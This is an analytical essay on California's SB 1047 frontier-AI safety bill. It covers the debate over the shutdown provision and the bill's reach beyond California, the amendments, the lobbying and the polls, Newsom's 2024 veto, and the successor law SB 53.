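Y Combinator wrote that the bill's "kill switch" and testing rules could act as a ban on open-source AI, and Fei-Fei Li made much the same argument about the kill switch. Developers cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, and the dispute was over whether the bill required them to.

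In early June the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model on machines in the custody or control of its developer or of a company running a computing cluster. Brookings thought the earlier wording clearly required the developer to control the model, but the mention of cluster companies left some doubt about downloaded copies running on rented servers. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described an amendment that made an exception for models anyone could obtain under a standard licence. CalChamber had some reason to find the exception hard to interpret, as it did.

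The privacy committee tried to simplify the definition of a full shutdown. From 20 June, it meant stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", and Wiener called the new wording "crystal clear".

In July, the bill's text left unclear whether the shutdown rule covered copies outside a developer's control, though the committee's intention was plain. Ramaswamy noticed that the words about control applied only to derivatives, so the duty to stop a covered model had no such limit. But the bill also classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, which would have put downloaded copies under the limit. In August, Wiener changed the second item in the shutdown rule to "a covered model controlled by a developer", after which nobody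 could reasonably claim that the rule reached other people's copies. Gandhi therefore had firmer grounds for citing the limit when he defended the bill's treatment of open models later that month than Wiener had in July.

Ramaswamy also argued that the rule would require a kill switch in every model, because a developer cannot know before training whether a model will cross the thresholds. But companies budget for training runs of this size, and the bill relied on the developer's own reasonable estimate of the cost. He also feared that hackers would exploit a switch built into a model. The committee's staff had already explained that a developer could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trained or ran the model. The final text also required developers to weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

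### Leaving California

Y Combinator claimed in its letter that companies outside California would be "free from this burden as written", which would give developers a strong reason to leave. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* listed this among the letter's main concerns. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, as the state's privacy laws did. Gandhi told the House Democrats the same in August. Ramaswamy replied that the text contained no such link to California.

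Ramaswamy was right about the wording. The July text defined a developer as a "person" who trained or fine-tuned a covered model, and a person as almost any individual or private organisation, without mentioning where it operated. The final bill kept those definitions and added no clause about doing business in the state. California's main consumer privacy law has such a clause, so Wiener's comparison weakened his own argument. SB 1047's closest equivalent was its definition of critical infrastructure, which referred to effects "in the state", but that concerned where a disaster happened.

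But the missing clause doesn't support Y Combinator either. The bill did not exempt anyone for being outside California. Ramaswamy's argument relied on the courts' presumption that a state's laws stop at its borders. A judge might well have refused to apply the rules on training to a company that trained its models in Texas. The rules on release are different, because a company that sells access to customers in Los Angeles is acting in California. Ramaswamy cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case, for the principle that states may not burden interstate commerce too heavily. California won that case and kept its ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even from farms in other states.

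Moving the head office would therefore probably have achieved little unless the company also gave up its Californian customers. Wiener and Gandhi were roughly right about the likely effect, but the bill did not contain the clause they described. Wiener could easily have added such a clause, and it would have strengthened his position.

Whether companies would have left California anyway is an economic question. Wiener wrote that Miami and Austin "are not a thing" in frontier technology. Ramaswamy countered that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. He also noted that Apple and Meta were holding back AI products in the European Union because of its rules. His figures covered the whole technology industry, and companies able to train a covered model were a tiny part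 of it. The European cases involved withholding products from customers, which is a more realistic danger than relocation.

In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional economies, traced Silicon Valley's success to its dense networks of companies and to engineers who moved freely between them. Her account gives a reason to doubt that the bill would have caused an exodus of companies from California, because a company can move its offices to Austin much more easily than it can move those networks.

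### What the amendments conceded

| Change | Month in 2024 | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Limited duty exemption abolished | June | A sound criticism, though the change made the bill stricter |
| Shutdown limited to models the developer controls | June, corrected in August | A real ambiguity, partly of the committee's making |
| Perjury removed | August | Mostly a misreading |
| Reasonable assurance replaced by reasonable care | August | A misreading, but also a lower standard |
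| $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | August | A real gap |
| Frontier Model Division abolished | August | Opposition to a new regulator; a real concession |
| Fines only after harm or an imminent threat | August | Anthropic's request; a real concession |

The June amendments mostly strengthened the bill. The privacy committee made audits compulsory and closed a loophole that would have let a developer avoid most of the rules by copying its own model and calling the copy a derivative. The bigger concessions came after the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August, by 11 votes to 3, according to FastDemocracy.

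Removing the Frontier Model Division from the bill meant the state would not get a specialist regulator. The Division would have reviewed developers' certificates, charged them fees and advised the Attorney General about possible violations. The Government Operations Agency would have taken over fewer duties: updating the compute thresholds, regulating audits and issuing voluntary guidance.

Other August changes made the bill stricter. Wiener brought the first compulsory audits forward from 2028 to 2026 and required developers to publish redacted protocols. He also addressed a reasonable complaint from Ramaswamy, who had warned that competitors might obtain confidential reports through public records requests. The final bill exempted the protocols and audit reports held by the Attorney General from such requests.

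The change to enforcement mattered most, and Wiener had misdescribed this part of his own bill. On 1 July he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The text allowed fines for violations from 2026 onwards, whether or not anyone had been harmed. His error was as clear as Y Combinator's about jail, and it made the bill look milder than it was.

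Anthropic, a frontier model developer that the law would have covered, asked Wiener to remove enforcement before harm occurred, and he largely agreed. Brookings called this the most significant amendment and said it greatly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. But Brookings overstated the change when it wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Only the percentage fines depended on harm or an imminent threat. Court orders became easier to get, because the final text dropped the July text's requirement of harm or an imminent threat. The Attorney General could no longer fine a careless developer before an accident, but could ask a judge to make it comply.

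Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the company viewed the amended bill favourably, but was not certain of this judgement and still found parts of the bill worrying or ambiguous. A year later Anthropic supported Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

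## Lobbying, public support and the governor's veto

The August amendments won Anthropic's guarded approval but changed few other opponents' minds, and most of them had already begun lobbying Newsom. SB 1047 had passed every vote comfortably, but Newsom could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. In the final votes, the bill had enough supporters in the Senate for an override but was five or six short in the Assembly.

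### The campaign for a veto

a16z hired Jason Kinney to lobby the governor, Lovely wrote in The American Prospect, citing Fast Company. Kinney had co-founded Axiom Advisors, one of the top-earning firms in Sacramento, and that August Capitol Weekly (2024) called him "one of the few folks inside Gavin Newsom's inner circle". Outside the Capitol he is better known for his birthday dinner at the French Laundry, a Napa Valley restaurant, where Newsom broke the state's Covid rules. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California before, hired its own lobbyist with close ties to the governor.

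Some opponents didn't need to hire lobbyists. Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor, had supported both Newsom and Wiener in the past, according to White and Korte's Politico article *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). He was also one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. His motive is hard to infer from his investments, because he had stakes in both OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Anthropic, which leaned towards it, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Garry Tan, who ran Y Combinator, was another prominent opponent. In July his firm hosted an event where start-up founders questioned Wiener sharply and Andrew Ng made a surprise appearance to attack the bill.

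Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, came out against the bill on 16 August, the day after the eight House Democrats wrote to Newsom. Lovely could find no earlier case of her opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill. Her critics pointed to her household's holdings in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, worth between $16 million and $80 million, and to Wiener's interest in her seat, which her daughter Christine was also expected to seek. Pelosi's spokesperson told Lovely, for an article in The Guardian, that Pelosi owned no stocks herself and had no part in the transactions. Pelosi also had an ordinary political reason to side with the bill's opponents, since many of them worked in San Francisco, which she represented.

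Lovely also added up career donations to Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna, another of the eight. He counted $4.2 million from AI companies, their investors and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill, including gifts from the companies' employees. The total is weak evidence about this one bill because almost anyone who represented Silicon Valley for long would have a high one.

In one of the trade groups' letters, sent before the Assembly's final vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill, calling it premature and a duplicate of federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). To show what was at stake for America, the Chamber cited McKinsey's global estimate that generative AI would add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains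 that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

How much companies spent lobbying on SB 1047 is hard to determine, because their reports list the bills they worked on without dividing the money between them. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 from January to June 2024, but that covered SB 1047 and dozens of other matters. Google spent $10.7 million from July to September, its highest quarterly total ever in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). CalMatters (2024) reported that this filing listed more than 30 bills. A bill that would have made Google pay news outlets for their content probably accounted for more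 of the money than SB 1047 did.

On 13 September, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, Google gave $107,500 to the campaigns of 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. The legislators had already voted on the bill, and Newsom received none of the money.

In Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), Olle accused a few wealthy companies of a "multi-million dollar campaign" against the bill. She may have been right, but the published totals reach the millions only if Google's record quarter of spending is counted as part of the campaign. The totals also leave out a16z, which ran the most vocal campaign, and whatever the co-sponsors spent on their own lobbying.

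### The coalition behind the bill

By mid-September more than 100 organisations and companies had endorsed the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union supported it. More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and producers, including Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes, wrote to Newsom asking him to stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, also backed the bill. Elon Musk had recently called Wiener an "utter scumbag", but he backed the bill a few days after talking to Hendrycks about it.

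More than 110 current and former employees of the five leading AI companies also asked Newsom to sign. They called the bill's requirements "feasible and appropriate", and their judgment carried weight because some of them would have had to do the testing. But they were a small fraction of those companies' staff.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thought the drawbacks of such a broad coalition outweighed its benefits for the co-sponsors. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted, he wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA, that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some even dismissed it. In his view, they supported the bill because they disliked AI and would welcome anything that "hurts AI".

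He was partly right. Alexander, who supported the bill, also thought the union's letter to Newsom was mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, though he saw more interest in existential risk in the later open letter. But few political coalitions share a single motive. Among the opponents, Mozilla wanted AI regulated, while a partner at a16z wanted model developers to have no liability. Actors' reasons for signing a letter also don't affect whether a laboratory should test its models for the ability to help make bioweapons.

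Ball warned more persuasively that if AI safety groups allied themselves with unions and campaigners against disinformation, their movement could become "just another generic left-wing cause" and the "anti-AI" movement that its opponents already accused it of being. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller proposals on audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

The unions also gave the co-sponsors less leverage with Newsom than their size suggests. The Teamsters had twice persuaded the legislature to pass bills requiring human operators in heavy driverless trucks. Newsom vetoed the first in 2023 and announced his veto of the second the day before he rejected SB 1047.

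### What voters were asked

Both sides paid for polls or publicised them, and the results differed widely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). CalChamber promoted the opponents' poll, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, which Rosenblatt (2024) carried out for the firm Bold Decision. Economic Security Project Action commissioned YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, wrote its September questions with Ball, who opposed the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

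| Poll, 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely California voters | None against | 77% in favour |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely California voters | None in favour | 28% in favour, 46% opposed |
| YouGov, September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | None against | 78% in favour, 12% opposed |
| AIPI with Ball, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% in favour, 25% opposed |

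The Binder interviewers described a proposal under which companies would test their most powerful systems, add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed a danger of catastrophe, and answer to the Attorney General if they did not. That was a fair outline of the bill's aims, but it mentioned neither costs nor the new state office that was in the bill at the time. YouGov used almost the same description four months later. Olle's figure of 80 percent came from a follow-up question on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option.

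Rosenblatt's question was much worse. It included claims that small start-ups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. An earlier question had included a promise of up to 11 million new jobs from AI. The August version of the bill did include a new regulator, but a small start-up would have had to spend tens of millions of dollars on computing before the bill's safety duties applied to it. CalChamber told Lovely that the question drew on the bill's language about penalties. Even with this wording, the opponents did not get a majority.

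The jointly worded poll is the best of the four, because Ball had a strong reason to make sure it presented the case against the bill properly. Respondents read that SB 1047 might concentrate power in the industry and harm open models, and that future systems might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported the bill. The supporters' lead shrank to 54 percent against 28 after respondents heard more arguments, and to 48 against 33 after they learned who was on each side.

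A majority of Californians probably favoured something like SB 1047, though the 62 percent support in the joint poll was well below the national figure of 80 percent that Olle cited. Few of them probably cared much. AIPI itself acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues, and someone who approves of a bill after reading a paragraph about it may never notice its veto.

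### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, one day before his deadline. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he rejected some of the opponents' best-known arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He disagreed that California had no role in addressing national security risks from AI, a claim that had been the core of OpenAI's case and much of Lofgren's. He did not mention open models.

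Newsom's main objection was that size is a poor measure of danger. He wrote that SB 1047 covered only the most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He had a point about the text, because no agency could lower the $100 million threshold, so a cheaper model would have been exempt from the safety duties however dangerous it became. But that was a reason to extend the bill, and its opponents had spent the summer asking Wiener to exempt smaller developers. Alexander doubted that anyone had opposed SB 1047 for being too easy on small models.

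Newsom also feared that the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". He offered no evidence for this, and the same risk applies to any partial measure, including the laws on deepfakes and watermarks that he signed the same month.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating AI by how it is used suits problems such as discrimination or privacy, where the harm depends on what a bank or hospital does with a model, but it does little to stop a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen. The complaint about basic functions was also exaggerated, because the bill's duties concerned critical harm. A company that used a large model to summarise emails would have had no new tests to run.

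Rules on how AI is used were no easier to pass. KQED reported that a California bill against AI discrimination failed in 2024 after nearly 100 companies, including Pfizer and Blue Shield of California, opposed it.

Newsom wanted regulation to follow an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading researchers had helped to write it. That was a weak answer, since researchers' involvement is not empirical evidence, and in May he had conceded that existing models lacked the dangerous capabilities he had in mind. Wiener was more convincing when he said the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while he could still amend the bill. By contrast, Newsom said he had offered amendments to the driverless truck bill.

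### The co-sponsors' replies

*Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, includes separate replies from the three groups. None of them addressed Newsom's argument about size.

Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because experts had warned that catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Nothing on the scale of the bill's critical harms followed in the next year, but that does not show the veto was a sound decision. His claim depended on how likely a disaster was, which nobody could reliably estimate in 2024. Newsom, who said he shared the worry, never explained why waiting for better analysis was safer than signing the bill and amending it later.

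Olle blamed the veto on "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry" and its wish to keep "a hands-off regulatory environment". The governor had just signed 17 AI bills, so "hands-off" doesn't describe his approach to AI as a whole. It is a fair description of the rules on catastrophic risk, where companies were still bound only by their own promises.

Gandhi wrote that the bill had energised young people and that the public deserved both safety and innovation: "We don't have to choose". Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, similarly defended the veto, telling Politico that it was "not a binary choice". This shared principle could not settle whether the bill struck the right balance. Gandhi also told The Guardian that there was a "moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street". The divide was mostly between the public and the companies' owners. AIPI's *New Poll*,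 an earlier survey, found that 64 percent of voters who worked in technology supported the bill, compared with 59 percent of all voters.

### Why he vetoed it

Friedland (2024), in a Georgetown University newsletter on AI policy, gave Newsom's stated reasons and noted that observers also saw lobbying and the opposition of California's members of Congress as key factors. Newsom had encouraged that view days before the veto, when he told the Los Angeles Times that a decision like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". Conway and Kinney were better placed than most to be that person. Newsom's written reasons also match the opponents' campaign so poorly that it is natural to look for other reasons.

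But Newsom had long favored new technology. He had written a book urging governments to adopt it faster, and a year earlier he had vetoed the first bill to restrict driverless trucks. He also did not always do what the industry wanted. In 2024 he signed a bill limiting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of NetChoice and Chamber of Progress.

Newsom had also given a simpler reason in public. "I want to maintain our dominance," he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce and godfather of Newsom's eldest child, on stage in mid-September. He warned that signing the wrong bills over several years could seriously harm California's competitive position. The veto message mentioned this concern only briefly, noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and referring to not curtailing innovation. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics,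 pointed to the state budget, which rises and falls with the income tax paid by wealthy technology workers. Catie Stewart, who used to work for Wiener, thought that a governor with presidential hopes would be afraid to anger technology donors.

Newsom was probably already inclined to veto the bill, and the campaign made it easy. Pelosi and the eight House Democrats mattered more than the hired lobbyists because they let him reject a bill from his own party's legislators with senior Democrats on his side. Olle's explanation, that money and influence killed the bill, is plausible but unproven. What Kinney and Conway said to him in private is unknown, and he might have vetoed the bill without hearing from either.

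Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*. Google and OpenAI welcomed the veto the same day.

### From the veto to SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li and other experts would advise the state on AI safeguards. Olle found it "ironic" to give this job to an outspoken opponent of the bill and doubted that it would achieve anything meaningful. Li answered that if running a start-up was a conflict of interest, then the big technology companies had one too, and they had always had the largest say in policy.

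Olle was too pessimistic. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener built these ideas into SB 53. Encode Justice, by then called Encode, and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

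SB 53 kept the published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, it turned promises that companies had already made into legal duties. It dropped the parts that developers had feared most: the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and fines tied to the cost of training, which it replaced with a maximum of $1 million per violation. It also dropped the compulsory yearly audits, so it covered two of the three subjects that Ball had proposed to handle separately.

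The new law still relied on size, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. It did not exempt large models used for basic functions, and it placed heavier duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue (Akin Gump, *California Governor Newsom Faces Deadline for Privacy and AI Bills*, 2025). Newsom may have found a size threshold acceptable in a law with lighter duties, but he had not made that distinction when he vetoed SB 1047.
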